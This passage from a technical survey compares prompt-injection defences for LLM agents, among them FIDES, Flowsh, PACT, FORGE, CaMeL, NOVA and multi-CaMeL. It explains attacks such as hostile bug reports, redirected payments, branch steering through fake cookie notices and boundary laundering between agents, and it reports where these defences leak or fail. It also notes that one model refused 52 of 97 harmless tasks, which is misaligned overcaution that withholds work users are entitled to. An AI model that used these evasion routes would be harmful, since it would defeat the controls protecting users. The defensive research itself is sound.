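That assumption is doubtful for agents that often ask for permission. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

Labels also make agents more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost between 1.6 and 4.3 times as much with FIDES as with the basic agent with rules, depending on the setting. PRUDENTIA roughly doubled the cost again. The amounts were small, at most about 6 cents a task, and Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce them.

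*Flowsh*, from November 2026, extends the approach to the shell, the text interface through which coding agents run other programs. FIDES applies its rules before a tool runs, but nobody can reliably predict from a shell command's text what it will do. So Flowsh monitors the command as it runs and updates the labels whenever it reads a file or receives data from the network. Flowsh holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer. It also stores labels with the files, so an untrusted download stays untrusted in later sessions.

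Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits. The sandbox requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. None of the 19 test attacks succeeded when nobody was available to approve actions, even though the attackers could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This is a stronger test than AgentDojo's because the result doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled.

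### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has also added experimental support for FIDES to its command-line coding assistant. A typical use is an agent that handles a software project's bug reports, which anyone can write, and that may also have access to private files. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an attacker uses a bug report to get the agent to read a file of secrets. FIDES allows the agent to read the file, but then labels the agent's context private and blocks it from posting a public comment.

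By default, the planning model sees only a variable in place of untrusted text, but the developer can choose to show it the text. Showing the text is simpler and avoids a second model call, and the rules still apply. However, one hostile report then makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. Microsoft describes this as a limitation and is considering labels that apply to single messages or expire.

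Forgotten labels are another risk. According to the May announcement, the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so an attacker could use such a tool to get around the rules. The default in Microsoft's documentation is safer, because it treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted. But it still treats them as public, so a forgotten label on a payroll database could let the agent send out salaries.

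The feature was still changing in November 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new experimental setting for labelling messages and fixes for conversations reloaded from storage. The software now treats reloaded messages cautiously if they have no recorded label. Taint tracking works only if labels last as long as the data, which is harder to ensure in a product with saved sessions than in a benchmark run.

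### What an observer can infer from the agent's actions

Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made when it started from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means that everything public is the same. In other words, if someone repeated exactly the same calls with different secrets, an outsider would see the same public results. The calls therefore can't copy a secret into a public place.

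The definition of explicit secrecy keeps the calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a confidential report and to visit a certain company's website if the report recommends buying that company. If the rules class opening a web page as harmless, the visit goes ahead. It contains no text from the report, but the website's owner may notice the visit and guess the recommendation. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule it out, because visiting the site and doing nothing each satisfy the definition.

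A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out implicit flows as well. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with public effects. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. ACE can catch some implicit flows because it has a finished program and can examine both branches before running it, whereas FIDES can examine only the steps that the model takes.

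One choice reveals little, but a deceived model might reveal more through a long series of choices. A developer can reduce this risk by treating every action that outsiders can observe, including opening a web page, as a public channel. The formal result also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input, and it doesn't cover clues such as the timing of actions or the size of network messages.

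### The parts that have to be trustworthy

FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, and the tools' descriptions and code are all trustworthy. A malicious tool description, like those in ACE's strong threat model, would enter the conversation as trusted text, and the software would have no basis for blocking the actions that followed. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such attacks, and cases where the user pastes in hostile instructions. The rules also don't catch ordinary mistakes, such as the model misunderstanding an honest request.

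The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. If someone has since shared it more widely, the label is too strict, which is inconvenient but safe. Labels that are too permissive are more dangerous. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its repositories labels files from private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have copied an outsider's text into such a file. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it. Any injection the detector missed would then count as trusted.

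Finally, someone has to choose rules that suit each tool, which can be difficult. If the bill-paying agent's payment tool requires every argument to be trusted, the agent can't take even the amount from a stranger's email. If only the decision to pay has to be trusted, as in the AgentDojo test, the tool will accept a false account number from the email. Separate rules for each argument could allow the amount to come from the email but require the account number to come from the user or a saved list of suppliers. The agent could then pay known suppliers safely, but the user would have to confirm the account number of anyone new.

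## Checking where each argument came from: PACT

In FIDES, a single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the software may then refuse a payment even if the user supplied every detail. PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) lets the model read the email and propose a tool call, then checks where each argument came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT as a policy enforcer for agents that choose one step at a time.

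### Why judging the whole call is too coarse

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The page has to supply the body of the email but must not supply the recipient. A rule that blocks the call whenever any argument depends on the page would refuse this harmless request, while one that lets the page influence any argument would let an injection redirect the email.

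Fan and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can avoid both errors. Their proof compares two calls to the same email tool:

- harmless: recipient from the user, body from the web page
- attack: recipient from the web page, body from the web page

A monitor that sets one trust threshold for the whole tool checks only the least trusted argument. In both calls that argument comes from a web page, so the monitor must allow both or block both.

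The PACT paper concludes that an agent can safely read untrusted text and even use it in a tool call. The danger arises when that text determines an argument that carries authority, such as one that sets where data or money goes or which command runs.

Fan and colleagues count FIDES among the defences that judge whole calls, along with CaMeL, which tracks values through a program written in advance. This is unfair to both, because their policies can check individual arguments. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a FIDES policy can set one limit for the decision to call a tool and another for each argument. Xiang and colleagues give an example of a CaMeL policy that checks only the attendees of a calendar event.

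The main difference between PACT and FIDES is that PACT has no label for the conversation, so it doesn't check whether untrusted text influenced the agent's decision to call a tool. The agent can therefore keep working after it reads a hostile email, but an injection could also make it call a dangerous tool using only trusted arguments. Fan and colleagues exclude this attack from their guarantee.

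### Roles, provenance and contracts

Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles. The role determines how trustworthy the argument's source has to be.

| Role | Examples | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, accounts, web addresses, file paths | The user or a more trusted source |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data | The user or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
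| Credential | Passwords, access keys | A trusted constant |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries | Any source, including outsiders |
| Selector | Identifiers, filters | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Settings such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

PACT ranks sources in four levels. Constants from the agent's own software are the most trusted, followed by the user's words, the results of internal tools, and external material such as emails and web pages.

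Every value carries a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of sources that contributed to it, τ is its trust level and B is the set of checks it still has to pass. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the tag

⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

When two values are combined, the result's tag keeps every source and every outstanding check from both and, as in FIDES, takes the lower of their trust levels. Before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's tag with the contract. The argument's trust level must reach the minimum for its role, none of its sources may be on the contract's forbidden list, and no required check may be outstanding. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

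The tags stay with the values when the agent changes its plan. Suppose an agent copies a server address from a web page, has an internal tool reformat it, and then passes it to a tool that configures a company's servers. The reformatted address may look like the product of an internal tool, but its tag still lists the web page as a source, so a contract that forbids web sources will block the call. When Fan and colleagues removed this history in a controlled test, 80% of attacks failed, down from 100%. Each check uses only what has already happened, so PACT doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

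A contract can also let a trusted procedure, such as a confirmation step, issue a certificate that waives one failed requirement for particular roles. If a user confirms an account number from an email, the certificate could let the agent use the number as a payee but not as a shell command. The number's tag would still list the email as a source.

### A payment with three arguments

Suppose a user writes, "Send $80 to Dana, account 4471, and copy the description from her invoice into the message." The agent reads the invoice, which arrived by email, and calls a payment tool with a recipient, an amount and a message. The table shows how PACT would treat each argument if the contract required the user to supply the recipient and the amount.

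| Argument | Permitted source | Value the user wants | Value an attacker might substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | User | 4471, from the request: passes | Another account, from the invoice: fails |
| Amount | User | $80, from the request: passes | $800, from the invoice: fails |
| Message | Anyone | Description, from the invoice: passes | False statement, from the invoice: passes |

Either failure would stop the payment. The false message would go through, because PACT doesn't judge the text in a content field. The requirement for the amount was chosen for this example. Fan and colleagues list typical argument names for each role, including "recipient" and "account" for targets, but they don't list amounts.

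If the user had written only "pay the bill in this email", the recipient and the amount would both have come from the email. PACT would then have blocked a genuine bill as well as a fake one, unless the contract allowed the user to confirm the details.

### AgentDojo with five models

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule by itself, supplying the correct source of every value in advance. PACT classified all 17 prepared cases correctly, allowing nine harmless calls and blocking eight attacks. All the cases mixed trusted and untrusted arguments, so this mainly confirms the reasoning in the proof. In a related test of less detailed contracts, no attack succeeded at any level of detail. The share of harmless tasks completed was 8.3% with the call treated as a single unit, 58.3% with one threshold for all of a tool's arguments, and 100% with roles.

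They then ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to write the contracts and infer the sources. "Security" in the table is the percentage of attacks that failed. CaMeL's security was 100% with every model.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Security, no defence | Security, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 96.3 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 100 |
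| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 88.9 | 96.3 or 100 |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 or 100 |

Fan and colleagues call the first three models the strongest, although Qwen-plus completed the most tasks without a defence. With the first three, PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security. PACT's security with Qwen-plus and Qwen-turbo is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its results table. A separate comparison with the same utility figure as Qwen-turbo's also lists 96.3%, so the lower figure is probably right for Qwen-turbo.

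The security figures are based on very few attacks. They are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests one result for each of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals rather than for the hundreds of pairs in the full benchmark. With Qwen-max, PACT stopped the one attack that had succeeded against the undefended agent, and utility fell by 8 points. Even if the attacks were a random sample, zero successes in 27 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 10.5% at the 95% confidence level.

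The comparison with other defences is also uncertain, because the version of FIDES that Fan and colleagues used in the PACT study probably behaves differently from the original. It was no more secure than the undefended agent with any model, and less secure with two. In the FIDES team's own AgentDojo test, no attack broke the rules. Fan and colleagues' version of CaMeL may also behave differently from the original.

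### When the labels or contracts are wrong

Fan and colleagues say PACT could fail because its enforcement rule is wrong, or because a correct rule receives a wrong source or role. They attribute most of the remaining errors to wrong sources and roles. On 20 real tools, their software assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct source 77.4% of the time.

Sources are hard to infer because the model writes each argument as new text. PACT first looks for an exact match with the user's words or an earlier tool result, and then for a recognisable transformation of one. If the source is still unclear, PACT treats an authority-bearing argument as untrusted and uses a language model to infer the source of any other argument. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another provenance-based defence, also identifies rewritten arguments and legitimate reuse of text as difficulties for such checks.

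Even a correct match shows only where a value appears, not why the model chose it. If a user's request mentions two suppliers, a hostile email might cause the model to pay the wrong one, and the account number would still match the user's words. The context label in FIDES avoids this problem, but it also blocks many more harmless calls.

The effect of wrong roles depends on the pattern of errors. When Fan and colleagues changed half the roles at random, PACT, backed up by some general rules, still stopped 88% of attacks and completed 72% of harmless tasks. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped only 40% of attacks. A developer who misunderstands what "target" means could therefore do more damage than one who makes scattered mistakes.

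Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) had similar trouble inferring roles in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, their software missed 25.9% of the arguments that carried authority. Writing contracts by hand may be practical for a small set of tools. Fan and colleagues spent 75 minutes setting up contracts for 15 tools, and over the following seven days PACT blocked all 13 attacks among 280 calls without blocking a harmless one.

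### FORGE: two policies in one system

FORGE, first released in February 2026, allows a more direct comparison between rules for the whole context and rules for each argument. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built it to enforce rules written in Datalog, a database query language (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, and checks this record against the rules before the action runs.

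They wrote two policies for AgentDojo. One follows FIDES and blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The other, called the provenance policy, makes three main checks.

1. If untrusted text may have influenced a call that sends something out, every destination must come from the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source.
2. The user's request must ask for the kind of effect the call would have, such as deleting or cancelling something.
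3. For most effects, the user or the operator's records must also identify the specific target.

The second check covers part of what PACT leaves out. If a user names a file but never asks the agent to delete anything, an injection can't get the file deleted just because the name came from the user.

Palumbo and colleagues tested both policies on GPT-4o, using one standard AgentDojo attack. They ran each configuration five times, with 97 harmless and 949 attacked tasks per run. The results below are percentages for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

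| Defence in addition to the reminder | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success | Attack success, not counting blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Tools chosen in advance | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| FIDES-style policy | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Provenance policy | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The last column corrects for a Slack task in which AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent merely attempts it. The two policies were about equally secure, but the provenance policy completed nearly twice as many tasks. Without the reminder, it completed 57.3% of tasks, compared with 32.2% for the FIDES-style policy, and the attack success rates were 1.7% and 1.5% respectively.

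This is good evidence that rules for individual arguments can preserve more useful work. But the test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the variables that FIDES uses to keep its context trusted, so the 33.2% isn't a result for FIDES as a whole. The study also doesn't show whether FORGE is better than PACT, since the two teams used different models and different numbers of attacks. Neither AgentDojo test used attacks adapted to the defence.

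With the reminder, all the attacks that still succeeded made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls but not answers, so it could not block these attacks.

### Trusted values the user didn't choose

A value can come from a trustworthy source and still be wrong. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder, every file name comes from the same list, so provenance can't show which one the user meant. FORGE handles this request by finding the largest file itself and comparing its identifier with the agent's choice. It also has to keep earlier versions of the list, because otherwise the next largest file would become an acceptable target after the agent deleted the right one.

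The provenance policy had no such rule for hotels. In three attacked runs without the reminder, an injection made the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the expensive one was in the trusted catalogue. FORGE couldn't check whether the hotel met the user's requirements for price and rating, so it allowed the booking.

Ameur and colleagues call such values "trusted-but-unauthorized". In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. An outdated directory could cause the same mistake without an attacker. Their defence, IntentFlow, lists what the user authorised and compares each authority-bearing value with the list. It uses a directory written by hand to identify "my manager".

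In a test with 50 of these substitutions, a check based only on provenance let them all through. IntentFlow stopped them all and allowed all 50 harmless requests. But Ameur and colleagues supplied a correct list of the user's intentions for each request, used artificial tasks and didn't run PACT itself. In another test, where the agent had to identify the right online service, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. It allowed 28 when a simulated user who never made mistakes could confirm the unclear cases.

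### The payee and the amount

A payment policy that CaMeL's developers published for AgentDojo's *send_money* tool shows most clearly how hard it is to write a good rule. According to Xiang and colleagues, the policy allows a payment only if the recipient comes solely from the user and is allowed to see all the payment details. They argue that this works for the benchmark but could block legitimate payments or allow harmful ones elsewhere.

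If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the account number may appear only in the email or an attached invoice. The policy would block the payment even if the bill were genuine, so it is too strict about the payee. Trusting the sender wouldn't fully solve this. As Costa and colleagues note, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but this doesn't show that the account number is correct.

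The same policy is too loose about the amount. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain shop, and the agent looks up the price online. A hostile page could supply a much higher price. The policy would allow the payment because the user chose Joe as the recipient and the policy doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

PACT could also require the user to supply the amount, but the agent could not then look up the price of the flowers. A spending limit would reduce the possible loss and still let the agent use online prices within that limit. The developer could again use a saved list of suppliers for the payee.

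Some newer designs try to derive the right rule from each request. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which uses a model that hasn't seen any outside content to work out which sources may supply each important argument. AuthGraph then compares these sources with the ones the agent actually used. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) similarly distinguishes outside information that fills in a task the user authorised from information that adds a new task. If a user asks the agent to pay an emailed bill, the email could count as an acceptable source for the account number even if the bill is false.

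*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) has the same difficulty, even though it compares argument values as well as tools. An isolated model lists the expected tool calls using only the user's request and the tool definitions. The ordinary agent then does the work, and software compares each of its calls with the list.

1. If the tool and all its arguments match, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
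3. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against an agent that Gong and Deng had told to obey commands in tool results. PlanGuard reduced this to zero and wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless actions. But most of InjecAgent's injections require tools that the user's request doesn't need, so the result provides little evidence about how PlanGuard handles false arguments.

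Gong and Deng acknowledge this gap with the example request "Pay the bill in the email." The isolated planner can predict that the agent should make a payment, but it doesn't receive the email, so it can't verify the account number or amount. They plan to add software that extracts such details by fixed rules. The software could confirm that the agent copied the account number correctly, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

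## CaMeL on computer screens and among several agents

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) has a model write a complete program before anything runs, then tracks every value while the program executes. FIDES and PACT instead let a model choose one step at a time, and they check each call as it comes. Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The original version protects a single agent with clearly defined tools. Other teams have since applied its ideas to agents that operate a computer screen, give work to other agents, or keep information between requests.

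### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL starts from the dual LLM pattern and adds checks on where values come from and where they go. Willison explains the design with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. The planner sees the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
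3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address. The interpreter stores the address in another variable and records that it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. A policy is a small function that examines a call's arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.
5. If the policy recognises the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

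CaMeL gives every value two kinds of tag, which it calls capabilities, one for the value's sources and one for its permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event. Its permitted readers might be the user and the people invited, and its description might count as trusted only if the user wrote it. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, CaMeL's don't grant access by themselves, because a policy decides what each combination of tags permits.

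The design also helps with privacy, because the company that runs the planning model never receives the contents of the user's emails or files. A user could therefore plan with a powerful online model and read private documents with a smaller one running at home.

### Policies and gaps in the tags

Someone has to write a policy for each sensitive tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete. The DeepMind team acknowledged that users would also have to maintain these policies.

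Strict policies also block many legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without any attacks, it completed 49, blocked 26 and got 22 wrong.

CaMeL plans first, so its planner has to write code that handles results it hasn't seen. Developers must therefore document the exact form of each tool's output. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters because a task may require several versions of the program and many calls to the quarantined model.

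Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks values. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public. The program could then email the "yes" to anyone, revealing that the balance is high. An attacker who can't influence the planner can't add such code, but the planner might write it by accident.

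CaMeL's reruns of failed programs are another source of leaks. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on private data, so each rerun may reveal a little more. Dongol shows that the arguments of a blocked call can also reveal private data if an attacker can see them.

### Planning before the agent can see

An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or a keystroke, and looks again. This seems to rule out planning before looking at the screen. A click at a given position might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is there, whereas a tool for sending email does the same thing every time. But a planner that looks at the screen also reads whatever advertisers and strangers have put on it.

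Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the next step is more predictable than it seems. The number of possible screens is practically unlimited, but a planner can usually list the few situations that matter. For example, if a user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the browser may be closed, open on another page, or already showing a weather site. The planner can write instructions for each case without knowing which one it will meet.

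Their method is called NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action). The planner writes a program made of steps like these.

1. A quarantined vision model describes the screen.
2. A quarantined language model compares the description with a prediction from the planner, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns a fixed verdict.
3. The interpreter uses the verdict to choose one of the branches in the program.
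4. If that branch contains a click, the vision model finds the position of the button. The interpreter clicks there and checks whether the screen changed.

The planner never receives the description, the verdict or the position. Foerster and colleagues also gave the planner general advice on steps common to many tasks, such as dismissing cookie notices, searching within a website and retrying failed clicks.

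Programs for computer use are much longer than those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, and each run skips roughly half of their steps. The table gives averages per program.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use without NOVA | Computer use with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

The method depends on the extra branches. Programs solved 11 of 60 tasks within three tries without NOVA, and 35 with it.

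### How much work the agent can still do

Foerster and colleagues tested NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. GPT-5 wrote the plans, and three other models read the screen. Each of those three had first attempted the benchmark alone, as an ordinary agent limited to 15 steps. For each model, the next table shows how many of the tasks it had solved alone were still solved with NOVA.

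| Model that reads the screen | Tasks solved alone | Still solved in one try | Still solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The paper's main claim is that NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. For that figure, NOVA got five tries at tasks that Claude had solved in one, and a task counted as solved if any try succeeded. With one try, NOVA kept 28%. A user's agent that made five tries would need some way to recognise the successful one, and couldn't always undo the others.

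The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small models, which again depends on extra tries. UI-TARS alone succeeded on 24.4% of the benchmark in one try, and NOVA with UI-TARS succeeded on 29.0% within three tries. Both figures include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default because it can't grade them. With those tasks included, NOVA with UI-TARS succeeded on 22.0% in one try, slightly worse than UI-TARS alone.

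The results would probably be better today, because they depend mostly on the planner and all these models are old. On the same 60 tasks, the three screen-reading models scored within four percentage points of one another. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, the number solved within five tries ranged from 4 to 12. Vague requests, such as an OSWorld task that asks the agent to increase the font "here", will remain difficult for any planner that can't see the screen.

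They also built a version based on FIDES, but had to give its planner yes-or-no answers about the screen because it couldn't otherwise choose between branches. This version solved about as many tasks as the CaMeL version but sent the planner the whole history at every step. Running the models on 17 tasks, with up to five tries each, cost $76.07, compared with $5.40 for the CaMeL version.

### When the screen chooses the branch

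NOVA's planner is safe from text on the screen, but the vision model's output still determines which branch of the program runs. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on that choice "branch steering". In their main example, the program contains a step for dismissing cookie notices, and an advertisement on the page looks like one. The agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The attack works without adding any action to the plan because the program assumes that the vision model's answers are true.

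CaMeL normally uses policies to limit the damage from a false value. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it has little to check in the coordinates of a click. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried two checks based on other models. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other has a model from a different company also examine the screenshot.

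Neither check was reliable. The first flagged 6 of 10 fake cookie notices but also wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The two together flagged 5 of 10 more advanced fake notices and wrongly flagged 3 of the 17 harmless tasks. Both checks missed an image that the researchers had altered to mislead the vision model. Adding both checks also more than tripled the cost.

The agent cannot take an action that is not in its plan, so the harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains. One false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong website or make it fail. Foerster and colleagues argue that to redirect a bank transfer, an attacker needs a task that already includes a transfer and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient field and another about the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

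An agent that pays bills through a bank's website always has a transfer in its plan. A false invoice might redirect that transfer without any mistake by the vision model, because the model could read the attacker's account number correctly and the program would type it in.

Two papers from October 2026 continue this work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) agrees that trusted planning doesn't stop untrusted values from steering authorised branches. Its defence, COBRA, adds constraints to the branches. One of the tests is whether permissions expire when the program moves to another branch. COBRA's planner asked for clarification in 20 of 22 cases where the request was too vague.

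*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) lets the planner see a partly masked screen. The planner refers to hidden values by name, as in the dual LLM pattern. In one recorded run, it typed a command to install a text editor add-on, with part of the download address in a variable it couldn't read. The planner can react to what happens, but a hidden value may still determine which software the computer downloads.

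### An injection that crosses from one agent to another

Many developers now divide work among several agents. A central agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and calls specialised agents much as it would call tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

In the demonstration, a user wants the agents to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent can query a database, and another can send Slack messages and emails. The database contains a prompt injection.

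1. The database agent's program fetches the records and returns them. Its planner never sees them.
2. The orchestrator's program has a quarantined model summarise the records. The orchestrator's planner doesn't see them either.
3. The program puts the summary into a sentence that tells the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treats this sentence as a request from its user, so its planner reads all of it, including the injection. The planner writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outsider.

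CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. But the notification agent's user was another agent's program, and the request contained text written by a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They prove that the problem is general, assuming only that agents can return a tool's result and use it in a later call. In a system of at least two agents arranged as a tree, any agent that receives untrusted data has another agent above or below it. If the other agent is below, the first can put the data into an instruction for it. If the other agent is above, the first can return the data, and the agent above can put it into a new instruction. Either way, some honest request leads a planner to read untrusted text.

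The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction, which is in plain language. The data goes into named variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't see. In the example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the provided content to the recipient, and would put the summary in a variable.

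The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, because asking the orchestrator to follow this format wouldn't be enough. It also sends each variable with its tags. The receiving agent needs them to enforce its policies, because they record whether a value came from a stranger and who may read it.

### Security and utility with several agents

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks per model in each configuration. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, so the table omits its attack results. All figures are percentages.

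| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

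Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% represents only about nine attacks in 4,745, but all of them involved boundary laundering. The demonstration and the proof are better reasons to adopt multi-CaMeL than the benchmark, because an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that although no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any defence, this doesn't show that it could resist stronger ones.

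Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. It completed 91.1% of the remaining tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in task completion from multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent. The further drop was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, where CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

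Most of the failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. In others, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead. The orchestrator's program, written in advance, then continued as if the data were correct.

The tests used no policies, so they measure only whether an attacker can add or change actions. A hostile record could still put false information into Julie's summary. The design also covers only agents arranged in a tree, where an agent gives work to those below it. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also has the same gap in its tags as CaMeL, so its interpreter might accept an instruction that untrusted data influenced indirectly.

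### SPA: protecting later requests

An agent that remembers earlier work can carry an injection from one task into a later one. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday, the user tells it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, any instruction hidden in it could change Tuesday's plan. But without any information from Monday, the planner can't identify the invoice to pay.

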